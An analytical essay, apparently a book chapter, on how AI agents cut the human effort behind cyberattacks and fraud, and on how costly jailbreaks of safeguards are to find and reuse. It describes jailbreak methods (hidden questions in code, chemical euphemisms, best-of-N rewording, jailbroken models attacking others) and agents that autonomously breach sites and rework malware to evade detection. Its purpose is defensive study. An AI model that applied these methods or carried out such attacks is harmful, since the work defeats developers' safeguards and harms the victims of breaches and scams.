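*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, Russian-aligned spies whom Anthropic calls GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole mail from at least eight. AI agents prepared and sent deceptive emails, watched for people who fell for them, and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A person made each targeting decision but otherwise stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

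Choosing 20 targets takes very little time, so humans controlled this operation closely without doing much work. Counting their decisions would therefore overstate how much a shortage of attention limited the operation. The spies also wanted particular ministries and drone manufacturers, so they would have gained little from thousands of extra victims.

GTG-20006 also automated the work of changing malware once security products can detect it, which used to take skilled people some time. The group's agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and reworked it until they no longer did. Faster detection still shortens the time each version is useful, but that hardly matters to the attacker if machines do the reworking. Anthropic warns that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

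The same report also describes a French-speaking activist who, working alone in the spring of 2026, targeted 42 organizations, mostly connected with European politics, and gained internal access to at least 14. The campaign ran for a month on stolen access keys, so somebody else paid for the model. If the activist worked 160 hours that month, each breach took at most about 11 hours on average, including the time spent on the 28 or so organizations the activist did not get into. The true figure would be lower, because the activist also built a search engine for looking up supporters of a political movement by name in the stolen data.

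Human time may still have been scarce for a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. The group targeted about 50 organizations in several regions, and its AI agents kept collecting information and looking for software flaws while the members were away. One of these automated searches found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. The members did hands-on work only against victims in China, although the agents had been searching abroad. The agents may have found more openings than the members had time to follow up, but the group may have had other reasons for focusing on China, such as working in a familiar language.

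Some attackers reduce the effort per victim by choosing a target that holds many other people's data. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for large data thefts, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. If each customer counts as one victim, even 40 hours of purely manual work would come to about 12 minutes per victim. AI agents did nearly all of the work, but the human time per victim would have been low even without them. A defense that makes each break-in take more human time therefore does little to protect the customers of such a provider.

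Anthropic reports growing autonomy, but it notes that people still make the decisions that matter most to them, including which targets to attack, how to make money and whether the results are any good. It also notes that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step. Autonomy lets one person reach more victims, but it doesn't determine how badly each one suffers.

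### Six hours from plan to theft

In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker used a set of AI agents to steal thousands of credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, traced the campaign to someone who probably wanted money. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker broke into an organization's cloud systems and built the agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. The agents solved technical problems and switched network addresses without a human operator.

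ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attack took less than six hours, including planning and building. If one person worked the whole time and the agents stole only 2,000 credentials, each credential required about 11 seconds of human work. This estimate excludes any time spent writing instructions beforehand, but the attacker can reuse those.

Eleven seconds per credential understates the effort per victim, because many stolen credentials no longer work or open nothing of value. As with the bank passwords that Herley discussed, most of the work of emptying an account comes after the credential is stolen, and the six hours do not include that work.

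When Google published this case in September 2026, it had not yet observed any attack, including this one, that ran from start to finish without people, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

### The Cairn campaign

The Cairn campaign, the source of two numbers in the worked example, most clearly shows what one operator can do with very little work. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, reports that the operator began on September 25 and described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By mid-October, agents had tried more than 1,200 shopping websites in four countries. Successful intrusions typically took the agents about 23 hours.

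At that rate, 100 breaches took about 2,300 agent hours, not counting time spent on sites where the agents failed. A person working at the same speed for 1,920 hours a year would need more than a year to complete the same breaches, which took the agents three weeks.

The upper limit on human effort is much lower than in the earlier cases. One person working three 40-hour weeks would spend 120 hours, or six minutes on each of 1,200 attempts and 72 minutes for each of 100 breaches. In the worked example, human time would cost this attacker more than machine time only above a little over eight minutes, so six minutes falls below that threshold. If several people ran the campaign, the limit would rise in proportion.

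The operator probably spent far less than six minutes per attempt. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge discovered the campaign and described it in *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026). The report links 14 control panels and more than 1,100 attack projects to the same cluster of activity, and describes apparently heavy automation in how agents received new tasks. Agents were typically told that the sites were real shops and that an automated check had confirmed they would accept an order. So the operator seems to have automated some of the screening of targets as well as the attacks.

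Fagerland's cost estimate roughly matches the figure of around $5 per project in Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026). Both are based on NorForge's research, so Radar Digital's figure does not independently confirm Fagerland's.

NorForge sells security for AI systems and stands to gain from alarming news about them, but others have checked the main claim. Reuters went through the operator's Cairn activity to identify the victims, and the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents.

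The harm from the breaches is harder to determine. Reuters could not establish how much data the operator took, if any. Deere found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site was separate and held only product support information. Snorre thinks the operator wanted lasting access to online shops and their payment systems in order to make money from it later. Until that happens, the average value of a breach, V in the cost model, may be close to zero. If so, the operator has spent $5,000 and three weeks for little or no return so far.

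Other campaigns ended in theft. Another Cairn operator whom Fagerland watched stole a large set of credit card data. The Israeli firm Gambit Security documented an agent-driven campaign that breached 25 companies and took at least 600,000 card records, as Claims Journal also reports. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed another campaign to a Chinese-speaking attacker who used an autonomous agent, but the confirmed impact came from manual work done alongside it.

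Fagerland could watch these operators only because they had left their control panels open to anyone on the internet. None of them was obviously working for a state, and he supposes that state-sponsored attackers know how to secure a control panel. The sample may also understate the effort attacks usually take, since someone who doesn't bother to lock a control panel probably doesn't spend much time on each victim either. Six minutes, or even an hour, therefore can't safely be treated as typical of attackers in general.

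### Nearly no effort, and no money

Artex is another framework for running agents that break into computer systems. Check Point, an Israeli security company, studied operators who gave it 292 objectives. The agents pursued these without further prompting from a person and produced 400,791 messages, about 1,370 per objective. If each objective took five minutes to write, a person could have written all 292 in about 24 hours.

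The operators gained no money. If a success means a payment, p was zero, and the cost per success, (wh + c)/p, has no finite value however cheap the attempts were. The agents had removed most of the labor of attacking, but the operators still had to turn access into money. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Mandiant, confirms that attackers use Artex and similar frameworks, so the case Check Point found was not an isolated experiment. Check Point sells defenses, and reporting that the attackers earned nothing doesn't help its sales, which is some reason to believe the finding.

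This result has two possible explanations. The operators may have run out of time to follow up what the agents found, in which case the need for human effort did protect the victims. Or the agents may have found nothing worth stealing, and more hours would not have helped. Better agents or more staff would bring in money if time was the constraint, but if the targets were worthless, the operators would first have to pick better ones.

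### The first attack with no person in the loop

On November 16, 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI carried out with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes the system behind it, which Google named exploit_agent. It combined several agents and language models, watched for security fixes to widely used software, and attacked systems through the flaws the fixes revealed. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

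Google said the attackers had automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which means finding a flaw and using it to get in. This is less than the headline suggests. A person still had to build the system and supply it with access keys for the models, and somebody presumably has to decide what to do with the websites afterward. In the cost model, h may have been zero, but F, the one-off effort, and m, the hours of work after each success, were not.

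Whether exploit_agent was the first depends on what counts as autonomous. A month earlier, Fagerland had presented Cairn as proof that agents could carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. Anthropic had called the GTG-1002 campaign the first documented large-scale attack that ran largely without people. Google and Anthropic sell both the models that attackers misuse and AI for defending networks, and claiming a "first" draws attention to the defensive products. The sequence is still informative without the label, because Google had seen no fully autonomous attack when it reported in September and thought it had by November.

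Otto gives neither a number of breaches nor a cost, so exploit_agent is weaker evidence about effort per harmful unit than Cairn. Google observed that failure matters little to attackers who work this way. After developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. AI had probably written them, and most did not work. For an unattended system, such failures waste only computing time.

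Otto also reports that the tools leave many traces because their makers chose speed over stealth. A defender who notices those traces could block the attacker or force them to change servers and accounts. Since there are no approvals left to slow down, such interruptions would be the only way to limit the attacker's time.

### Experiments on fraud

Some of the best evidence on fraud comes from experiments on volunteers, which measure AI's effect directly but stop before anyone loses money. Anthropic's August 2025 report includes a romance scam bot among its cases, so criminals have at least begun to use such tools.

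In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people and counted who clicked on a link. Some people received an ordinary phishing email. Others received a personalized one written by a human expert, by an AI system working alone, or by an AI system whose work a person checked and corrected. The AI looked up each recipient online before writing. Of the people who received the ordinary email, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for the expert's emails, 54% for the AI working alone, and 56% for the AI with a person's help.

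Each of the study's four groups had about 25 people, so the difference between 54% and 56% is less than one person. The study found no sign that human help made the emails more effective, but it was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

The difference in labor was much larger. An expert needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write the email, while checking and correcting the AI's work took under three minutes. Dividing by the click rates gives roughly an hour of human work per click for the expert, five minutes for the AI with a helper, and none for the unaided AI, apart from the work of building the system. Herley's argument that spear-phishing cannot scale assumed that a person had to research each victim, but here the AI did that research.

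For a fraud to succeed, a victim who clicks must still type in a password or send money, and the attacker must then get past any safeguards at the bank or employer. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, and such people may treat an unexpected email differently than the public does.

Heiding and Lermen later repeated the exercise with older people, who are frequent targets of fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), they sent emails written by commercial chatbots to 108 senior volunteers, and 11% fell for them. This is far below the earlier 54%, but the emails and participants were different, so the gap does not show that older people are harder to fool. A rate of 11% is still enough for a sender who spends no time on each recipient, since it would mean 1,100 clicks from 10,000 emails if it held outside the study.

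Romance scams take far more labor than a single email because the scammer spends weeks messaging the victim to win their affection before proposing a fake investment. Criminal groups hold thousands of trafficked people in compounds to do this work. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 people with inside knowledge of such operations. They estimated that 87% of the labor is routine conversation that a language model could take over.

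A small, week-long study tested whether an AI agent could replace a human operator in gaining people's trust and getting them to comply with a request. Volunteers chatted with both, without knowing that one was a machine. They trusted the agent more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators.

If AI took over all of the routine conversation and people kept the other 13% of the work, each worker could handle at most 7.7 times as many victims, a large increase for an industry that already uses thousands of workers. The test lasted a week instead of the usual months, and nobody asked the volunteers for their savings, so it is still unclear how much human persuasion the final request for money needs. A mistake at that point also sets the scammer back the most, because it can waste weeks of conversation.

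## Making each jailbreak cost human time

Some attackers in these cases got a commercial model to help them by claiming to do legitimate security work. Such a story takes minutes to invent and may keep working for weeks. Developers can make their safeguards much slower to get past, but how much of an attacker's attention this takes up depends on how often the attacker has to repeat the work.

### From a free request to a search

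Without safeguards, getting a harmful answer takes only as long as typing the question. Refusal training rewards a model for declining harmful requests, so asking directly fails, but rewording the question or borrowing a published trick often works. Anthropic tried 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by refusal training, and 86% succeeded. After the company added two classifiers, 4.4% succeeded.

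Anthropic calls these Constitutional Classifiers because they start from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. The list might allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. A language model writes sample requests and answers for every category on the list, and software translates them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developer trains the classifiers on these samples. One classifier reads each request, while the other reads the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off once the text looks too harmful.

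An attacker now needs a prompt that passes the input classifier, gets the model to comply, and produces an answer that the output classifier misses but a person can still use. Testers have done this by scattering a forbidden question through code for the model to reassemble, or by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings".

These disguises also tend to make the answers worse. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions, it answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. Worse answers lower the attacker's chance of success, p in the cost model. But the gap between the two disguises suggests that a patient attacker could find one that reduces accuracy less.

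### Hours per jailbreak, seconds per victim

Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to break one company's safeguard, after which every further harmful request goes through with no extra work. A rival's safeguard takes two hours to break, but the expert must spend two more hours on each new request. The first safeguard is 20 times stronger if measured by the time to a first success, but getting 100 requests through takes the expert 40 hours with the first safeguard and 200 hours with the rival's.

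The calculation for a reusable jailbreak needs three quantities. D is the number of hours it takes to discover the jailbreak, r is the number of harmful units it yields per day, and T is the number of days before the developer closes it. Human effort per unit is then

D / (rT)

This is the earlier formula for a tool that stops working after n successes, with rT in place of n. If discovery takes 40 hours and the jailbreak yields 100 units a day for seven days, each unit takes about 3.4 minutes of human effort. At 10,000 units a day, each takes about two seconds. An attacker whose agents do the work can reach that higher rate by renting more computing, without spending more of their own time.

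A developer can raise the result by making discovery slower (a larger D) or by closing jailbreaks sooner (a smaller T). It can also try to make each jailbreak fit only one request, so that the attacker has to adapt it by hand every time. If adapting it takes a hours per unit, the total becomes

D / (rT) + a

The new term does not shrink as r grows. If each unit requires 15 minutes of adaptation, someone who has 160 hours in a month and spends 40 of them on discovery can reach at most 480 units, however fast the machines are.

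Anthropic's approach to Fable 5 uses all three levers. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to detect and shut down any that succeeded. The model's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives the goal as making the remaining jailbreaks "sufficiently slow and costly" that Anthropic can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. This is close to a stated policy of limiting attackers' attention, although "costly" could refer to money as well as time.

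Each breach in the Cairn campaign used about $50 of computing, which is worth 100 minutes of work at $30 an hour. At that wage, a jailbreak that took 40 hours of work would add another $50 per breach if the developer closed it after 24 breaches. The developer would have a little under six hours to do so at 100 breaches a day, and about three and a half minutes at 10,000 a day.

### How long discovery takes

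Anthropic ran the first large test of its classifiers as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom 183 were active over two months. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. Nobody found one in an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product.

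In February 2025 Anthropic held a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers held for five days. On the last two days four participants answered all eight questions, and one of them, a two-person team, did it with a universal jailbreak. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. The challenge was easier than a real attack because Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. It was also easier because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have had to try out the instructions.

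The winners can't have worked for more than a week, but nobody knows beforehand that they will win. For an attacker with average skill, D is therefore better estimated by the 3,700 hours that the whole crowd spent per universal jailbreak. If the jailbreak then yields 10,000 units a day for a week, even 3,700 hours comes to only about three minutes per unit.

In January 2026 Anthropic published tests of four later setups, again with paid outsiders and eight questions about weapons. In the table, a "serious" jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

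| Safeguard | Queries by testers | Serious jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for those four |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for that one |
| Cheap screening, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for all five |
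| Production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

The production version refused only 0.05% of real traffic and used far less computing than the older systems, so it is practical for a company to run it on everything. The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker. At the oldest system's failure rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The zeros should also be read with caution, because experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the system with low-compute screening, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

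The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, has independently measured how much expert effort jailbreaks take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. According to UKTN (2025), the time needed rose from minutes to several hours. The institute still managed to jailbreak every system it tested.

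The gains were also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team (the people who attack a system to test it), reports that the time needed for a jailbreak ranged from about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models to about five hours for others. Some kinds of request took only about ten minutes. The talk attributes the difference to how much companies had invested in protecting against particular kinds of misuse.

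The 2026 results still run from hours to a few days:

- For GPT-5.5, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks for agents, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.
- For Fable 5, it took a few hours to jailbreak single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, and about two days to extend the method to agents that use tools, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. The institute did not get the model through a complete long attack. It warned against comparing these times with its other results, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods.
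- For GPT-5.6, released in July, it found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours, according to Penligent, a security vendor summarizing OpenAI's own documentation. The testers had more information about the safeguards than an ordinary user would.

So there does not seem to have been a second 40-fold improvement, though the tests differ too much to be sure. A six-hour jailbreak that yields 100 units a day for a week takes 31 seconds of human effort per unit. The true figure may be lower, because testers automate some of the searching. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's team using an algorithm to send a model thousands of prompts until it complied.

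None of these tests measures r or T. A tester who succeeds reports the jailbreak, whereas a criminal starts using it.

### How long a jailbreak lasts

A jailbreak works until the developer notices and fixes it. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues focused on the fix. They proposed that developers learn to block new jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to anticipate every one. Their method, guard fine-tuning, retrains a classifier on the observed jailbreaks and many similar ones generated by a language model. In their benchmark, this substantially reduced the success of both observed and unfamiliar jailbreaks, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests.

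The generated variants were very important for blocking unfamiliar jailbreaks, which fits the formula. After a fix, D is the time the attacker needs to find the next working jailbreak. If an hour of rewording revives a jailbreak that took 40 hours to find, D is one hour from then on. A fix that also covers the likely rewordings pushes D back toward 40 hours.

Peng and colleagues left real-time detection of new jailbreaks to later research. Detection is hard partly because r and T affect each other. Someone who sends 10,000 similar requests a day gives the developer much more to notice than someone who sends ten, so heavy use probably shortens a jailbreak's life. A jailbreak used sparingly could last for months, but it does less harm in that time.

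Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026 after researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, so the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. The company still trained a new classifier against it, which also flags harmless coding requests more often.

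The new classifier was ready within 18 days of the government's order, so the repair took at most that long. We can't tell from this how quickly Anthropic would have noticed a bypass that its finders kept secret. If the model had stayed online and a jailbreak that took 40 hours to develop had yielded 100 units a day for those 18 days, each unit would have taken 80 seconds of effort. The suspension prevented this, but a company can't take a model offline for every jailbreak.

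Anthropic also responds in more routine ways. Since Fable 5's launch, it has kept all traffic on that model and similar ones for 30 days so that staff can study attacks spread over many requests. When the model returned, the company opened a program for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, and it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms their severity. Its draft severity scale also lets graders raise the score of a jailbreak that has no near-term fix, which in effect treats a long T as adding to severity.

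Even fast retraining can be too slow. If a fix takes a day, an attacker who gets 10,000 units a day will have at least 10,000 before the fix arrives. A developer facing such an attacker needs a defense that acts within minutes, like suspending the account.

### Jailbreaks that fit only one request

The bounty results seem to be better evidence that jailbreaks are narrow than that they are slow to find. In the 2025 bounty, Anthropic received more than 30 reports that answered the easiest of the ten questions and only four that answered the hardest. Many of the best reports relied on rewording a question until it sounded innocent, and a rewording that works for one question may be useless for the next. One of the four people who completed the public challenge had to change the jailbreak substantially for some questions and feed in parts of the answer for another. Those changes count toward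 a in the cost formula.

Fable 5's public bounty had a similar result. SC Media reports that about 100,000 attempts, which took an estimated 1,000 hours, produced no universal jailbreaks and two jailbreaks that worked on specific, simpler tasks. Another testing firm, Trajectory Labs, needed five days and its own scaffold to exploit a Firefox flaw using Claude Opus 4.8, which was running behind an earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards.

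Under these tests, a jailbreak is narrow if it answers few different questions. That makes sense for weapons, because making one takes many different steps, but a fraudster needs the same kind of answer again and again. A jailbreak that only writes fake delivery notices would fail every test of universality, yet it could be used on ten thousand victims. The same is true of a jailbreak that yields a single exploit for popular shop software. To limit crimes that depend on volume, a defense would have to make attackers spend a lot of human time on each new victim, and none of the bounties measured that.

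Anthropic's severity scale comes closer, since its breadth score counts distinct targets as well as distinct tasks. But Anthropic excludes fraud and scams from the scope of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers unless they involve malware or another cyber element. Separate classifiers cover some of the excluded activities. The hours that experts spend on weapons questions are a poor estimate of the time a scammer needs, especially since some requests took the British testers ten minutes.

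### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the system usually sends it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. A detector that uses little compute first checks Fable 5's internal activity for signs of misuse, and a classifier then makes the final decision on whatever the detector flags. At launch, flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8, as did suspected attempts to train a competing model on Fable 5's answers. The system tells users when it switches models, which Anthropic reported happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

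By August 2026 the fallback model was Claude Opus 5. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Everyday medical questions now mostly stay with Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Opus 5 has its own classifiers, which Anthropic says also check files, search results and other material the model reads. The company says it is also factoring in signs of how trustworthy an account is.

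When flagged requests are routed to a fallback model, an attacker who gets past the classifiers gains only the difference between what Fable 5 and the fallback model can do, and may decide that this isn't worth 40 hours of work. Routing also lets a developer set the classifiers more cautiously, since an honest user who triggers one by mistake still gets an answer. However, an attacker can see from the routing notice which prompts have failed, which makes it a little easier to find one that works.

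For crimes that depend on volume, the weaker model may be almost as useful as the stronger one. It can probably write a persuasive email, and the Amazon case showed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Routing therefore protects best against harms that only the strongest model makes possible.

### From red-team hours to estimated risk

A developer still has to decide whether a given number of hours is enough. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to calculate this for a single large harm in their safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set limit. The developer plots each tester's completed requests against the hours spent. Banning testers would interrupt the experiment, so the developer lets them continue and adds time for each ban they would have received. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

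The developer combines the curves into an estimate of E(n), the extra time an attacker needs to get n harmful requests past the safeguards. If an attacker would otherwise complete Q requests a day, n requests take n/Q days without safeguards and n/Q + E(n) days with them. The model assumes that the attacker has the same chance of success at both points:

p_guarded(n/Q + E(n)) = p_unguarded(n/Q)

Suppose a plan takes 60 answers at two a day, or 30 days. If evading the safeguards takes four hours per answer, that adds 240 hours, or 30 eight-hour days, so the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same point. Experts then estimate how long people who attempt such a crime are willing to keep going. If only a quarter of those who would spend 30 days would spend 60, the safeguards stop three quarters of them from getting that far. The developer calculates the risk by multiplying the average chance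 of success by the expected number of attempts and the damage from each success, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI model.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. With their example numbers, risk takes three months to cross the limit, because novices need a long time to carry out the plan. A developer who can respond within a month is therefore fast enough.

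They acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false and argue that a developer can make up for this with cautious estimates. Sharing and automation put several of them under strain:

- **Attempts are independent.** A jailbreak that one person publishes reduces E(n) for everybody at once.
- **The number of attempts is fixed, and a new jailbreak does not change it.** An easy method could attract people who would never have started.
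- **Attackers want a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more.** In the example, experts judge that a novice can't use more than three. An agent can use thousands.

The safety case partly addresses jailbreak sharing. Testers keep working after release and can search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as a criminal would, so if someone publishes a jailbreak, the measured effort should drop sharply. The developer also buys jailbreaks whose price falls to what a novice might pay. A seller could resell the same jailbreak, but the developer would already have a copy to train against.

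Automation is harder to account for. If each daily update forces an attacker to spend 40 hours on a new jailbreak, the effort per request falls from more than 13 hours at three requests a day to about 14 seconds at 10,000. The estimate of how long attackers will persist also assumes that they search for jailbreaks themselves. If software does the searching, 30 extra days of evasion might take an afternoon of the attacker's attention, and the decision to continue would depend mainly on the computing bill.

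## Automated red-teaming and the price of a jailbreak

Automated red-teaming means using software, often another AI model, to search for inputs that defeat a safeguard. In most such systems, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge, usually a third model, scores how close the answer comes to the harmful help sought. The attacker model receives the score and writes another prompt, and the cycle repeats. A person who keeps rewording a refused request does the same thing by hand, but much more slowly.

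Once a loop like this works, a person only has to start it. The discovery time D in the earlier formula for human effort per unit, D/(rT) + a, shrinks to a few minutes, and the attacker pays for computing instead. Suppose a search takes ten minutes to start and costs $330, the price of one real attack from 2026. If the jailbreak then yields 100 units a day for a week, each unit costs 47 cents and takes less than a second of human time. If the developer closes the jailbreak after one day, each unit costs $3.30 and takes six seconds. Daily patching would therefore raise this attacker's cost per unit sevenfold but still take almost none of their attention.

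Automation can also remove the time a person spends adapting a narrow jailbreak to each new request (*a*), because a program can rerun the search for every request. At 15 minutes per request, adapting the jailbreak by hand limited one person to 480 units a month.

### From human testers to attacker models

In 2024, people were better than software at jailbreaking models. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers at Scale AI attack four defended versions of a small Llama model. They used 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Up to three testers tried each request, each for at most 30 minutes. On the three defenses that allowed a direct comparison, the testers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

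A successful jailbreak took the testers 13 to 17 minutes on average, not counting failed attempts. At 15 minutes each, someone working 160 hours a month could get at most 640 requests through, so these defenses did take up human time. But the testers could hold a conversation, which gave them an advantage over the automated attacks, which mostly had to succeed with a single message. About 92% of the testers' successes needed more than one message.

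Attacker models soon began working through multi-message conversations too. For *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), also from Scale AI, an experienced tester wrote one conversation that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help jailbreak other models. The same text worked unchanged on almost every other model tested. A model jailbroken this way plans an attack, carries it out over several messages, reviews why it failed and starts again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got harmful answers out of GPT-4o on 97.5% of requests, about as many as expert humans. The best attacker succeeded on 60.5% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was more robust.

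The tester had to do this work only once, because the resulting attacker can pursue any request against any target without more help. Strategies written by human experts also improved the attackers' results, most of all against robust targets.

Late in 2025, people still had an edge over automated attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks tuned to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The study also included a competition with over 500 human participants. On a selected subset of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans collectively succeeded every time.

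That comparison is between one program and the best efforts of a crowd, and it does not measure how many hours of human work each required. For a defense that relies on limiting attackers' attention, a program that succeeds 69% of the time unattended may be a bigger problem than a crowd that always succeeds.

### How much more attempts help

The simplest automated attack makes random changes to a request, such as odd capitalization, and sends new versions until one works, without learning from earlier attempts. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested this method on 159 requests in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. The attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, meaning the share of requests that got a harmful answer, was 0.6% when each request was asked once in plain language. It rose to 41% with up to 100 altered versions of each request and to 78% with up to 10,000.

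Hughes and colleagues found that success roughly followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts has the same proportional effect. If S is the attack success rate and N the number of attempts per request, then

−ln(S) = aN^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between models, and this a is unrelated to the adaptation time above. The two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, so making ten times as many attempts multiplies −ln(S) by about 0.53. In the table, the success rates for 1,000 and 100,000 attempts come from the formula, and the last column assumes a person needs one minute per attempt.

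| Attempts per request | Requests that yield harmful help | Time to make all the attempts by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 62% | 17 hours |
| 10,000 | 78% | 167 hours |
| 100,000 | 88% | 1,667 hours |

Additional attempts bring diminishing returns but never become useless. A person would need a month to make 10,000 attempts at a request the model keeps refusing, while an attacker using a program only has to pay for the extra attempts. A run of 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost $9 and had a 50% success rate.

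The curve flattens because requests differ in difficulty. A request with a 1 in 50 chance of working on each attempt will almost certainly work within 500 attempts, while one with a 1 in 100,000 chance will probably still be failing after 10,000. The exact shape of the curve is disputed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law, so the 88% in the last row is a rough extrapolation.

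Repeating an attack helps only if either the prompt or the target's response varies, since a thousand identical exchanges amount to one attempt (*Depth, Not Breadth*, 2026). The measured success rate also depends on how researchers count successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests seemed to work 100% of the time when the check only looked for phrases of refusal, but 50% when a language model evaluated the content of the answers and 42% in an informal manual review. An attacker who needs usable help gets a success rate closer to the lower two.

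Learning from failed attempts makes an automated search for jailbreaks more efficient. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave an attacker model a fixed number of queries to a target. The attacker succeeded more often when it could see the results of its earlier attempts than when each attempt was independent of the others, and the gap widened as the query limit rose.

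### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

A jailbreak should take more attempts as the target model becomes more capable, and fewer as the attacker model does. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target to measure how these effects balance. The attackers were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with their safety training removed. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

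Success depended mainly on the gap between the two scores. The researchers convert each score x to log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), and subtract the target's value from the attacker's. Their median curve across targets is

ln(S/(1 − S)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

By this formula, an attacker that scores 80% on the exam would succeed on about 71% of requests against a target that scores 60%. It would succeed on 31% against an equally capable target and on 10% against one that scores 90%. These rates are for the best of several attack methods, with up to 25 attempts per request.

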